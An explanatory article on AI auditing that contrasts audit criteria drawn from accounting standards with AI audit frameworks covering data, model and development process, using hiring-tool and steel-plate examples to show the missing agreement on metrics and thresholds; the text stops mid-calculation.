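# Auditing AI through its data, model and development process, and the missing agreement on audit criteria

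## What an audit is and what it judges against

In an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, an auditor systematically gathers evidence about the system, judges that evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The audit is meant to give people who did not build the system, such as customers, regulators and insurers, good grounds for trusting it or refusing to. Auditors call this justified confidence "assurance". Several published frameworks for AI audits cover the data used to train the system, the resulting model and the developer's process. Their criteria include fairness, explainability and robustness, but the frameworks differ on which criteria apply, how to measure each one and what score is good enough.

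In 1844 the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and much of the vocabulary of AI auditing still comes from accountancy.

### The parts of an audit

A standard definition comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and determining how far something meets the audit criteria. The criteria are requirements, which may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or an organisation's own policies. The auditor compares the evidence with these requirements, records findings of conformity or nonconformity, and then considers all the findings together to reach a conclusion.

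ISO wrote this definition for management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run itself. *Time to audit your AI algorithms* (Sandu, Wiersma and Manichand, 2022) uses a more general definition that also fits software: the auditor gathers evidence about an "audit object" and determines how closely its characteristics match established criteria. An audit therefore has five parts: an object, criteria, evidence, an auditor and a conclusion.

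A financial audit examines a company's financial statements, which its management prepares. The criteria are the accounting rules, and the auditor concludes with an opinion on whether the statements follow them "in all material respects", a phrase from the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200*.

A shop has 1,000 unsold bicycles that cost it €300 each. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 2 Inventories* (2026), an international accounting standard, requires a company to value its stock at cost or net realisable value, whichever is lower. Net realisable value is the estimated selling price minus the estimated costs of finishing and selling the goods. If the shop now expects to sell each bicycle for €280 and spend €20 selling it, the net realisable value is €260 per bicycle, and the shop should record the stock at €260,000. An auditor might count a sample of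 the bicycles, read the purchase invoices and look up recent sales. If the accounts show €300,000, the auditor has found a misstatement of €40,000.

Whether that misstatement affects the auditor's opinion depends on whether it is material, meaning that it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. An error of €40,000 may be material for a small shop but not for a multinational. Estimates also require judgement, so two auditors may disagree about whether €280 is a realistic price. They will still agree on what number they are looking for, because the rule defines it.

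A financial auditor's opinion has limits that also matter when the idea is applied to AI. IFAC describes the auditor's "reasonable assurance" as high but not absolute, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A clean opinion covers conformity with the accounting rules and does not assure anyone that the company will survive or that its managers run it well.

Accountants also have to work with a vague word, since international rules require a company to "present fairly" its financial position. A staff paper from the IFRS Foundation quotes the paragraph that defines fair presentation as representing transactions faithfully, in accordance with written definitions of assets, liabilities, income and expenses and written rules on when to recognise them. An auditor can work with the word "fairly" because many detailed rules support it.

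### Audits, evaluations and the people who do them

An evaluation measures something about a system, but it doesn't have to judge the result against a standard. If a laboratory reports that its model answers 83% of the questions in a medical test correctly, it has evaluated the model. Readers can't tell from that number whether the model passed, because nobody has set a passing score.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines an evaluation criterion as an aspect of a system's output, such as robustness, logical coherence or harmlessness, that evaluators need in order to say what a correct or high-quality response is. An audit criterion must also state what the audited object has to achieve. An auditor given only the word "robustness" would know what to look at but not what counts as a failure.

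Audits usually contain evaluations, as part of their evidence. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, draw on aerospace practice for what else an audit needs. They list three conditions:

- the auditors are independent and external
- the process is systematic and traceable, and follows a standard or certification framework
- the auditors test at the same level as the requirement, so that a requirement on a whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft

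Practices that go by the name of AI audit often lack these conditions, independent oversight above all, as Davis and colleagues observe.

Some of the confusion comes from social science, where an "audit study" is a kind of field experiment. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés and found that those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Several well-known algorithmic audits follow this pattern. They can expose serious discrimination without an agreed threshold, but they are measurements in the sense above and do not certify that anything meets a requirement.

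In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask much more of audits of the most capable systems. They want third parties with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to evaluate systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that testing a model in isolation is not enough to reach these judgments, because risk also comes from computing hardware and company governance, and because a model can cause harm inside the company without being publicly released.

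ISO sorts audits by who conducts them. In an internal, or first-party, audit, the organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf. External audits include those by a customer or another interested party (second-party) and those by an independent body such as a certification company or a regulator (third-party). The definition that Davis and colleagues take from aerospace would exclude internal audits.

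Internal and external audits each have a weakness that is hard to fix. Internal auditors can check source code, training data and model quality before release, while developers can still make changes. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because organisations conduct them differently and seldom share the results. External auditors are more objective, but if they start only after release, fixes come late and some of the harm has already spread.

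External auditors also differ in how much they measure for themselves. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the general standard for assurance work outside financial accounts. It separates attestation engagements, in which the practitioner checks someone else's measurements, from direct engagements, in which the practitioner does the measuring. If a developer computes its own fairness figures and hires a firm to check them, the firm is carrying out an attestation engagement.

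### How developers build a machine-learning system

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules. In machine learning, developers supply examples and an algorithm finds a rule that fits them.

Suppose a company wants software that sorts job applications. Its developers collect, say, 50,000 past applications and label each one according to whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. They set some aside as test data and keep the rest as training data. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the model, or fit it to the data, an algorithm runs the training data through it, compares the output with the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developers choose other settings themselves, called hyperparameters, such as the size of the model.

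Developers then test the model on the applications they set aside. This guards against overfitting, in which a model makes few errors on its training examples and many more on new ones. If the results are satisfactory, they release the tool and monitor it, since jobs and applicants change. Some systems keep learning after release. Sandu and colleagues note that these systems need frequent or continuous monitoring instead of a one-time check, and that the developer has to store every change to the algorithm along with the historical training data.

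Developers build the general-purpose models behind chatbots through the same basic steps, at a far larger scale. Most of their training needs no human labels, because the next word of a text serves as the label for the words before it. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. Other companies build products on these models, so the firm that sells a product may have neither the training data nor the parameters.

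Mistakes at one step can stay hidden at the next. A model whose training data came mostly from Europeans may work badly for a more diverse population. Sandu and colleagues also mention a medical model that was supposed to identify cancerous lesions but had learned to identify images from a particular piece of equipment instead. Such a model can do well on a test if the test images have the same quirk.

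The hiring tool could have a similar problem. If past recruiters favoured one group, the labels in both the training and test data will reflect that preference, and the model will score better the more closely it copies the recruiters. An auditor who sees only the score will miss this, which is a good reason to examine the data and the development process as well as the model. But the records needed to do so may not exist. According to Verma and colleagues, developers often regard documenting how they collected and handled data as slow and optional.

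### From a principle to a pass or a fail

Much of the disagreement about AI audits is easier to follow with four terms kept apart. The table applies them to the hiring tool.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A quality that people want the system to have | The tool is fair |
| Criterion | A condition that evidence can show to hold or not | The tool selects applicants from different groups at similar rates |
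| Metric | A quantity that shows how far the criterion holds | Impact ratio: one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group |
| Threshold | The value that separates a pass from a fail | At least 0.8 |

If the tool invites 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, which just meets a threshold of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the tool would fail on the same evidence.

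Every row of the table involves a choice. Suppose a more selective tool invites 10% of men and 5% of women. The gap between the groups falls from 10 percentage points to 5, but the impact ratio also falls, to 0.5. An auditor who measured the difference in rates would prefer this tool, while one who measured the ratio would fail it, even though both were applying the criterion "similar selection rates". So people who agree on a principle can disagree about the criterion, and even those who agree on the criterion can disagree about the metric or the threshold.

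Some criteria need no metric. Sandu and colleagues write theirs as normative statements, which describe how things should be. One is that the roles of an algorithm's owner, validator and user have a clear description. Another, from their example of a hotel-rating algorithm, is that users can find out what the rating is for. The auditor checks this by reading the travel company's website. Each criterion is either met or not, although auditors could disagree about what counts as "clear" in the first one.

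### What makes a criterion suitable

Auditors have a general test for whether a criterion is good enough to use. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may accept an assurance engagement only if the criteria are suitable, and IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria:

- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions.
- Completeness: they omit no factor that could reasonably affect those decisions.
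- Reliability: different practitioners who use them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they produce information that is free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended users can understand the information that results.

The users must also have access to the criteria. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify.

The standard uses customer satisfaction to show why suitable criteria are needed. One evaluator might count the complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction. Another might count repeat purchases in the three months after a first purchase. Either measure may be reasonable, but they will give different answers about the same company. Without suitable criteria, the IAASB explains, any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding".

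Two auditors can correctly apply the requirement "the system shall be fair" and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a driving job. The job requires a licence, which 60 of the As and 40 of the Bs hold, and the hiring tool invites all the licence holders and no one else. One auditor takes "fair" to mean similar selection rates, divides 40% by 60% to get 0.67, and fails the tool because the ratio is below the threshold of 0.8. The other takes it to mean equal chances for qualified applicants, and passes the tool because it invited every licence holder in both groups.

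So the requirement fails on reliability, and it fails on the other characteristics too. It is hard to understand, because an employer who reads "the system is fair" in a report cannot tell which of the two meanings the auditor meant. That also makes the statement a poor guide to any decision. The requirement is incomplete because it does not specify which groups to compare or at which stage of hiring. It is also open to abuse, because a developer can compute several measures and report the one that the tool passes. ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, gives a quick version of the test in its guidance on criteria. A rule is probably too vague for assurance if two materially different accounts of the same thing could both count as "properly prepared" under it.

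A better version might read, "Over the last twelve months of applications, the impact ratio for sex and for each ethnic group is at least 0.8." Two auditors with the same records would get the same answer, and a reader could understand it. Whether the criterion is relevant and complete is less certain. Given enough applicants, a tool that picked them at random would meet it almost perfectly but be useless, while the tool that invited every licensed driver would fail. Employers and applicants could still reasonably object that the criterion measures the wrong thing.

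Unless there are signs to the contrary, IAASB lets auditors presume that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised body of experts issued them through a transparent process and they are relevant to what users need to know. Even so, ICAEW regards ISO/IEC 27001, a well-known information security standard, as unsuitable on its own, and advises turning it into control objectives specific to the organisation under audit.

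If the criteria are unsuitable and the client cannot fix them, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Offering a lower level of assurance does not solve the problem, because criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough engagement are equally unsuitable for a limited one. But the practitioner may narrow the work to an aspect for which suitable criteria exist. For the hiring tool, that could mean a report on selection rates, with a warning that it does not cover fairness as a whole.

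For vague laws, ICAEW also suggests that management write down how it has interpreted the law and why, and that the auditor judge against both the law and that document. In an AI audit, this would let a developer write the definition of "fair" that the auditor then judges it against. IAASB recognizes this danger and considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define metrics and criteria, so that they do more than confirm what the company chose beforehand. That protects against a developer who picks an easy test, but if each auditor defines the criteria separately, two of them may again reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

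## Frameworks that divide an AI audit into data, model and development process

An auditor with suitable criteria still has to decide where to look for evidence. Since 2021, several groups of researchers and government auditors have proposed examining an AI system's data, its model and the process that produced it. They use similar terms but set the boundaries between these three areas differently, and they seldom say what result would count as a failure.

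### Objects, stages and criteria

Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022), in *Algorithm Auditing*, set out one of the more detailed schemes. They divide an algorithm into three constituents:

- Data: the inputs, the outputs and any simulated environment in which the algorithm learns
- Model: the objective function (the quantity that training tries to make as large or as small as possible), the mathematical form, the parameters and the hyperparameters
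- Development: the design, the building process and the infrastructure, including staff training

For the hiring tool, the data are the 50,000 applications and the recruiters' decisions on them, and the model is the fitted function. Development includes the choice to predict whom a recruiter would invite rather than who would do the job well. It also includes whether the people who made that choice had the training to see the difference.

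The authors then split the development process into governance and implementation. Governance covers the skills of the staff, who is accountable for what, and the standards that a model must meet before anyone accepts it. Implementation has five stages:

1. Data and task setup: developers collect and store the data, and specify what the model should predict.
2. Feature preprocessing: they turn the raw data into features, the variables that the model will use.
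3. Model selection: they train, validate and compare models.
4. Postprocessing and reporting: they add cut-offs and tools that help people interpret the output, present the results to stakeholders and assess the effect on the business.
5. Productionizing and deploying: the system goes through reviews by IT and business staff, and developers set up its interfaces and monitoring.

Koshiyama and colleagues choose four criteria from the themes that researchers group under "trustworthy AI", picking those they consider the most mature and impactful for engineers. Robustness, which they pair with performance, means that a system is safe, secure, hard to tamper with, accurate and reliable. Fairness means that it does not treat people unfairly because of protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. Explainability means that its users and developers can understand its decisions. Privacy requires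 developers to train on no more personal data than they need and to limit leaks. By the distinctions drawn earlier, these are closer to principles than to criteria, because evidence alone could not show whether a system meets them.

Crossing the five stages with the four criteria produces a grid of twenty cells, paraphrased here.

| Stage | Explainability | Robustness | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
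| Data and task setup | How developers collected and labelled the data | Accuracy of the data | Balance between groups in the data | Data protection impact assessment |
| Feature preprocessing | A dictionary of the variables | How developers built the features | Features that represent people fairly | Data minimisation |
| Model selection | How complex the model is | Validation of the model | Fairness constraints during training | Differential privacy |
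| Postprocessing and reporting | Added tools for explanation | Tests with inputs designed to fool the model | Measurement of bias | Model inversion |
| Productionizing and deploying | The user interface and documentation | Detection of drift, and continuous integration | Live monitoring of bias | Limits on users' queries |

### One row and one column

Suppose the developers of the hiring tool turn each CV into thirty features, including the applicant's postcode and a "continuity" score that falls with every gap between jobs. An auditor working along the row for feature preprocessing would first ask for the dictionary of variables, since nobody outside the team will know what "continuity" means. Under robustness, the auditor would check how the developers compute the score, and might find that a CV with years but no months produces a gap that never existed. Under fairness, the auditor would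 consider that gaps between jobs can be a proxy for having had children, as a postcode can be for ethnicity, so a tool that isn't given an applicant's sex may still disadvantage women. The auditor would also check whether the developers kept personal data that the tool does not need, such as home telephone numbers.

The privacy column follows personal data from collection to use. It begins with a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data the developer handles. Next comes data minimisation, the telephone-number check in the hiring example. At the model selection stage the entry is differential privacy, a family of methods that add random noise so that the result barely depends on any one person's record. In the usual definition, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single record, M is the training procedure, and for every set S of possible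 results

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding one applicant to the training data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

At the next stage, the auditor tests how much the model reveals about the people in its training data by attempting model inversion, an attack that reconstructs this information from the model's answers. Such attacks usually take many queries, so the column ends with limits on how often users may query the live system.

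Koshiyama and colleagues don't specify what value of ε would be good enough. A tool trained without differential privacy doesn't necessarily fail either, because differential privacy is only one of several protections. The other cells in the column list a document, a rule for handling data, an attack and a control on users. An auditor can use them to decide what to examine, but they include no criteria for judging the results.

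The paper comes closest to discussing thresholds in a passage on the trade-off between fairness and performance. Reducing a model's bias often makes it less accurate, and the paper leaves it to the designer to find "acceptable boundaries" for both by talking to the business and the end users and by studying the field's practices, standards and regulations. This is realistic, because an error that is tolerable in a film recommendation may not be in a medical diagnosis.

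The grid also leaves out staff training and accountability, which the paper had placed under development. They don't fit the rows, which are stages of implementation, or the columns, because the paper names governance as a theme of trustworthy AI but uses only the other four themes as criteria. An auditor could work through all twenty cells without learning whether anyone at the company had the authority to stop a release.

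Their idea of an audit is wider than ISO's in another respect. They define algorithm auditing as assessing, mitigating and assuring, so the auditor's work includes techniques for repairing the faults found. They require developers to retrain and reassess the model after a repair, but an auditor who fixes a model and then declares that it conforms is judging their own work, which accountants regard as a threat to independence.

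Koshiyama and Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, which sells audits and assurance of AI systems, as the article discloses. This financial interest is a reason for caution about their statement that companies are increasingly alarmed by the risks of their algorithms, and about their prediction of a new auditing industry. It matters less for the grid, which anyone can compare with the way developers build models.

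### What "development" means

Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, divide an audit into four phases: data management, model selection, development and operation. Their criteria are nearly identical to those in the grid, except that they combine accountability with privacy. Their data management phase includes task definition and feature work, which are separate stages in the grid.

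Akula and Garibay, however, use "development" to mean something much narrower than the building process: the phase in which developers add cut-offs, feedback mechanisms and tools for interpretation, present findings to stakeholders and assess the system's effect on the organisation. Koshiyama and colleagues call nearly the same work postprocessing and reporting. A company that ordered an "audit of development" could therefore receive either a check on the last steps before release or an inquiry into design, infrastructure and staff training, depending on the scheme.

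Akula and Garibay believe that auditors can examine each phase independently as a step towards auditing the whole algorithm. This would make the work easier to divide, but it is hard to reconcile with their observation that the phases interact in loops. Both papers mention a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and is normally easy to explain. If the developers have preprocessed the inputs heavily, however, the weights may belong to variables that mean nothing to a reader. An auditor who looked only at the model selection phase would see a simple model and miss this problem.

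Akula and Garibay also recommend that designers write a policy document in advance, stating what the algorithm is supposed to achieve. An auditor can then test the algorithm against those goals, although a designer can choose undemanding ones. They also point out that stronger privacy can make fairness harder to secure, a conflict that is easy to overlook in a grid with separate columns. If the hiring company deletes every applicant's sex and ethnicity to protect privacy, an auditor can no longer compare selection rates between groups.

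The two papers are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scheme is right. Both rank the same seven levels of auditor access in the same order, and both illustrate fairness with SAT scores as a predictor of success at college. Akula and Garibay also cite an earlier article that Koshiyama and Treleaven co-wrote. In their abstract, Akula and Garibay expect "audit thresholds" to be useful to people concerned with governance, but they don't propose any in the paper.

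### How government auditors divide the work

Supreme audit institutions, the national bodies that audit governments' use of public money, did project and IT audits before they began auditing AI. The institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint white paper on machine learning in public administration. According to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Germany's federal audit office (the Bundesrechnungshof), they based the paper on audits of traditional software projects, pilot audits of machine learning and scientific findings.

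*Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian audit office, summarises the white paper for other public auditors. Beckstrom begins with project management and governance, the area missing from the grid. Auditors can examine much of this area without special knowledge of AI, for example by asking whether the agency had a clear goal and whether anyone will be able to maintain the model after the outside consultants leave. The audit team also has less need for specialists if the agency has good documentation and staff who understand the model.

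On data, Beckstrom warns against testing a model on the records used to train it. Agencies should also limit personal data to what they strictly need, and check what they keep for bias. Model development covers the code, the records of hardware and software, and the reasons for choosing the algorithm. An auditor with enough technical knowledge can use this material to try to reproduce the model, or can train other models for comparison. If a simple model predicts as well as an opaque one, the agency will find it harder to defend choosing the opaque one.

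The British National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* explains why these auditors pay so much attention to the organisation around a model. It reports that developers often focus on optimising particular numeric metrics and may neglect compliance, transparency and fairness as a result. The developers are also almost never the people who own the model within the decision-making process, and those owners may not communicate what they require. In the hiring company, the personnel department might need to give rejected applicants a reason, while the developers know only that they should maximise accuracy. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the model does what its developers intended.

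The National Audit Office has also worked with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands to produce an auditing catalogue and a helper tool for collecting evidence. The catalogue covers governance, data and model development, and treats evaluation before deployment, change control and live operation separately. Change control matters because an audit describes a system at one point in time. If developers retrain the hiring tool a month later, the auditor's findings may no longer hold, and someone has to decide whether the change is large enough to require new tests.

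The Dutch Court of Audit treats model and data as a single area. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, list the five focus areas of its 2024 framework: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics, which the framework links to the other four. Brand and colleagues object that the model and data area contains too many different issues, and propose one heading for bias and fairness and another for robustness and safety. This would divide the area by criterion instead of by object, which suggests that neither is the obvious way to begin dividing an audit.

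Brand and colleagues also disagree with other public auditors about where an AI audit should stop. They describe a system as an input layer, an algorithm layer and an output layer, all running on ordinary IT infrastructure, and leave the infrastructure out of their study. Beckstrom thinks AI audits need elements of IT auditing because agencies tend to embed models in larger systems, and the Dutch framework includes IT controls. Including these controls seems wise, at least where nobody else is checking them. If any employee can replace the model file on the server, an auditor's test results may apply to a model that the agency no longer uses.

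In the more demanding parts of their proposal, auditors would check both the training data and the live data that enters a system after release for bias, privacy, ownership and origin. When an agency uses an outside supplier's algorithm, the supplier should provide documentation and earlier audits of the algorithm's reliability.

Brand and colleagues consider the general approach insufficient for large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and adopt a scheme by Jakob Mökander and colleagues. The scheme starts with a governance audit of the company that designs the model. Next comes a model audit, after the main training but before release, and then an audit of each application built on the model. These layers correspond to organisations as much as to technical parts. A government agency that rents a language model cannot provide the training data or the records of model selection, so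 its auditor would have almost nothing to put in the first three rows of the grid.

Brand and colleagues tried their general guide on a system that the Dutch foreign ministry uses in decisions on short-stay visas. In what they called a desktop exercise, they used only the government's public register of algorithms and did not contact the ministry. They could identify the data sources and saw that the ministry had carried out impact assessments. They found no information about the training data, data quality, bias testing or robustness testing, though the ministry may have run tests that it did not publish. The exercise suggests that a framework with many headings adds little if the auditor has only public documents to work from. For the same reason, their remark that the system appears to work according to its purpose deserves little weight.

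The table compares where these authors place the evidence.

| Source | Data | Model | Process | Missing or set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koshiyama and colleagues | Inputs, outputs, simulated environment | Objective function, form, parameters, hyperparameters | Design, building, infrastructure, staff training | Staff and accountability have no cell in the grid |
| Akula and Garibay | Collection, storage, task definition, features | Validation, optimisation, comparison of models | Final adjustments and reporting; reviews and monitoring | Staff training is outside the four phases |
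| Beckstrom | Separate test data, personal data, bias | Code, documentation, choice of algorithm, fairness | Goals, staff knowledge, maintenance | Deliberate attacks on a model |
| Brand and colleagues | Training data and live inputs | Algorithm, software libraries, outside models | Design, development, deployment | IT infrastructure |

The same fault can therefore appear under different headings. Suppose the developers of the hiring tool let some test applications slip into the training data, which inflates the tool's test score. Beckstrom treats this as a data problem. In the grid, it falls under model selection, in the validation cell. Brand and colleagues cover it under model evaluation, where they ask auditors to confirm that developers kept the test data separate. An auditor who covers everything will find the fault under any of these schemes. But if a company hires one firm to audit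 its data and another to audit its model, each may assume that the other is checking for overlap between the training and test data. Critics also say that any such division neglects the system in use.

### From framework to verdict: a steel-plate model

Koshiyama and colleagues leave it to others to set numerical criteria, as do Akula and Garibay. Stodt and Reich (2021), in *Machine Learning Development Audit Framework*, set such criteria and try them on a model that predicts faults in steel plates. Their workflow includes reviewing the application's risks, assessing the quality of the training data and assessing the model. The risks affect how strict the requirements should be, and a good model score means little if the training data are poor.

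One public dataset for this task, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Steel Plates Faults* (2010), has 1,941 records, each with 27 features and one of seven fault types, including stains, bumps and two kinds of scratch.

In the steel-plate audit, every fault type had to make up more than 10% of the test data. The data failed this requirement, so Stodt and Reich removed records and went on to the model, with these results:

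| Metric | Required | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.7201 | Pass |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.732 | Pass |
| F1 on altered data | 0.67 | 0.711 | Pass |
| Neuron coverage | 0.85 | 0.85 | Pass |
| Top-2 neuron coverage | 0.70 | 0.625 | Fail |
| Plausibility | 0.80 | 1 | Pass |

Accuracy is the share of plates for which the model names the right fault. F1 combines two other shares, precision and recall. If the model labels 50 plates as having bumps and 40 of them do, its precision for bumps is 40/50 = 0.80. If 60 plates in the test set really have bumps, its recall is 40/60 = 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

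F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

or about 0.73 in this example. With several fault types, developers usually compute F1 for each and take an average. The score on altered data is a test of robustness: it shows how far performance falls when the inputs change, in this case from 0.732 to 0.711.

Neural networks are built from many small connected units called neurons. Neuron coverage is the share of these neurons that at least one test input activates beyond a chosen level. It is adapted from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program their tests run. Top-2 coverage is usually the share of neurons that rank among the two most active in their layer for at least one test input. Researchers dispute whether either figure measures anything useful. The model passed the audit's coverage requirement with exactly the minimum, 0.85.

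### How much the steel-plate results show

The rule about fault types has a sensible purpose. Suppose a test set of 400 plates contains only 12 with stains and the model identifies 8 of them. Its measured recall for stains is 67%. With so few examples, the standard error (the typical random error in such an estimate) is about 14 percentage points, so the auditor would know very little about how well the model finds stains.

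Removing records can satisfy the rule without fixing this problem. The auditor could discard plates with common faults until fewer than 120 plates remain, so that the 12 stained plates exceed a tenth of the total. That would leave the same 12 stained plates and less evidence about everything else. Discarding the stained plates would also satisfy the rule if the auditor no longer counted stains as a type, but the audit would then not cover stains. Collecting more plates with rare faults would address the problem, so a minimum number of plates of each type would be a better requirement than a percentage. A percentage rule also works badly for other tasks. A model that recognises the ten handwritten digits could never pass, because ten classes cannot each make up more than 10% of the data.

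A rebalanced test set also differs from a factory's output, and may contain a mixture of plates that the factory never produces. If common faults are easier to recognise than rare ones, the model will be more accurate on the production line than in the test, and if they are harder, it will be less accurate.

The model passed on accuracy by 0.0001, and one more mistake would have made it fail. Even if the test used all 1,941 records in the public dataset, each plate would count for about 0.0005. In a set of 393 plates, for example, 283 correct answers give an accuracy of 0.7201, and 282 give 0.7176.

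Chance has a much larger effect than one plate. Suppose the test set held about 400 plates, roughly a fifth of the public dataset. The standard error of the measured accuracy p with n plates is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.72 × 0.28/400) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.76. A model whose true accuracy was only 0.70, and which therefore ought to fail, would still reach 0.72 on such a test about one time in five. To be reasonably confident that the true accuracy exceeded 0.72, an auditor would need a measured value of about 0.76.

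The result therefore shows little about whether the model meets the requirement, though it does show that the model has learned something. If seven fault types each make up more than 10% of the test data, the most common makes up less than 40%, so a model that always guessed that type would score below 0.40.

Even a better sample would not explain why the threshold was 0.72. Stodt and Reich give no source for any of their thresholds. A steelmaker could derive one from the accuracy of its human inspectors, or from what it costs to ship a faulty plate and to scrap a good one. Without a reason of that kind, nobody can tell whether 0.72 is strict or lenient. Because the threshold nearly matches the result, readers may also suspect that someone chose it after seeing the result. Nothing proves that this happened, but an auditor can rule it out by recording the thresholds before the test.

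These criteria do fairly well on reliability under ISAE 3000, because another auditor with the same model, data and definitions could recompute the figures and reach the same verdicts. They are weak on relevance, because a plant manager cannot decide from a pass at 0.72 whether to trust the model with tomorrow's plates.

The article's title lists data, model and development process as subjects of the assessment, but the steel-plate results include no finding on the development process. Records were removed after the data failed a requirement, so there was a process decision to examine. An auditor would want to know who made that decision, which records were removed, and whether anyone wrote down the reasons. With that information, a reader could have judged whether the later scores came from a fair test or an easier one.

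## How training data is audited

The steel-plate audit tested one property of the data, the balance between fault types. A fuller data audit starts with where the records came from, then covers their documentation, make-up, labels and any overlap with the test data. It ends with a list of what the auditor could not establish. Most of these checks produce a number, but few have an agreed pass mark.

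### Origin and permission

The auditor first traces each part of the data to its source and checks whether the developer had the right to train on it. Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing*, a guide submitted to the European Data Protection Board in 2023, lists questions for this step, including why the developer chose these sources, which legal grounds cover the use of personal data at each stage, and whether anyone assessed the need for sensitive data. Applicants sent the hiring company their CVs to get a job, so the auditor would look for a legal basis for using those CVs to train software.

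When developers take data from elsewhere, permission often depends on a licence. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, checked the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections. Developers used these collections for fine-tuning, the further training that follows a language model's main training. The audit had four steps:

1. Collect every licence reported for the dataset in its paper and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where researchers share code and data.
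2. Look for a licence that the creators gave to the data itself, and not just to the accompanying code.
3. Identify the type of licence.
4. Record whether it allows commercial use, requires credit, and requires derived works to carry the same terms. If a dataset has several licences, apply the strictest.

Hugging Face listed no licence for 69% of the datasets. Mahari and colleagues searched further and cut the share without a known licence to 31%. They also report that Hugging Face's labels were too permissive in 27% of cases, but this figure includes restricted datasets that had no label. The creators of 432 datasets allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use, gave no licence for 217, and marked 93 as restricted. Contributors had often mistaken a project's code licence for its data licence.

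A correct license label doesn't prove that a text may be used, because people who compile text from websites may not own the copyright in it. Permission can also change. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that since 2023 website owners have been rewriting their robots.txt files, which contain instructions for automated crawlers, to restrict scraping for AI. A collection built from older copies of the web will not reflect those changes, so the auditor has to decide whether permission at the time of collection is enough.

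### Documentation

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a standard document that describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. But a developer may train a model on hundreds of datasets, and even complete datasheets are hard to combine. Mahari and colleagues built a tool that generates one searchable record of sources, licences and languages for a whole collection of datasets.

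The auditor compares the documentation with the data. Galdon Clavell's questions cover the dictionary of variables, the number of people in the data, the rules for cleaning records and the methods for filling in missing values. If the hiring company's documents describe applications from 2019 to 2024 but the file has none from 2020, someone should be able to explain why.

Documentation can also disclose a problem without measuring it. DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. Its curators wrote in the datasheet that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", but they did not say how much.

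### Comparing the data with the people it serves

To check representativeness, an auditor compares each group's share of the training data with its share of the people the company will use the system on. Suppose people over 55 make up 4% of the hiring company's expected applicants but 1.6% of its 50,000 training records. That is 800 records, while a proportional share would be 2,000. Dividing the training share by the applicant share gives 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. There is no general rule for how low this ratio may fall.

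Suppose the company collects more applications until people over 55 make up 4% of the data, then sets aside 2,000 applications at random as test data. About 80 of these will come from people over 55. The auditor wants to know how often the tool rejects applicants whom recruiters invited. If recruiters invited a fifth of each age group, the auditor can use only 16 of the 80 older applicants and 384 of the 1,920 younger ones. If the tool rejects 4 of the 16, the measured error rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 52%. If it rejects 38 of the 384, the rate is 10%, with an interval from 7% to 13%.

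The tool appears to treat older applicants much worse. But if its true error rate were 10% for everyone, it would still reject 4 or more out of 16 about 7% of the time. To measure a rate near 25% to within 5 percentage points, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² ≈ 288

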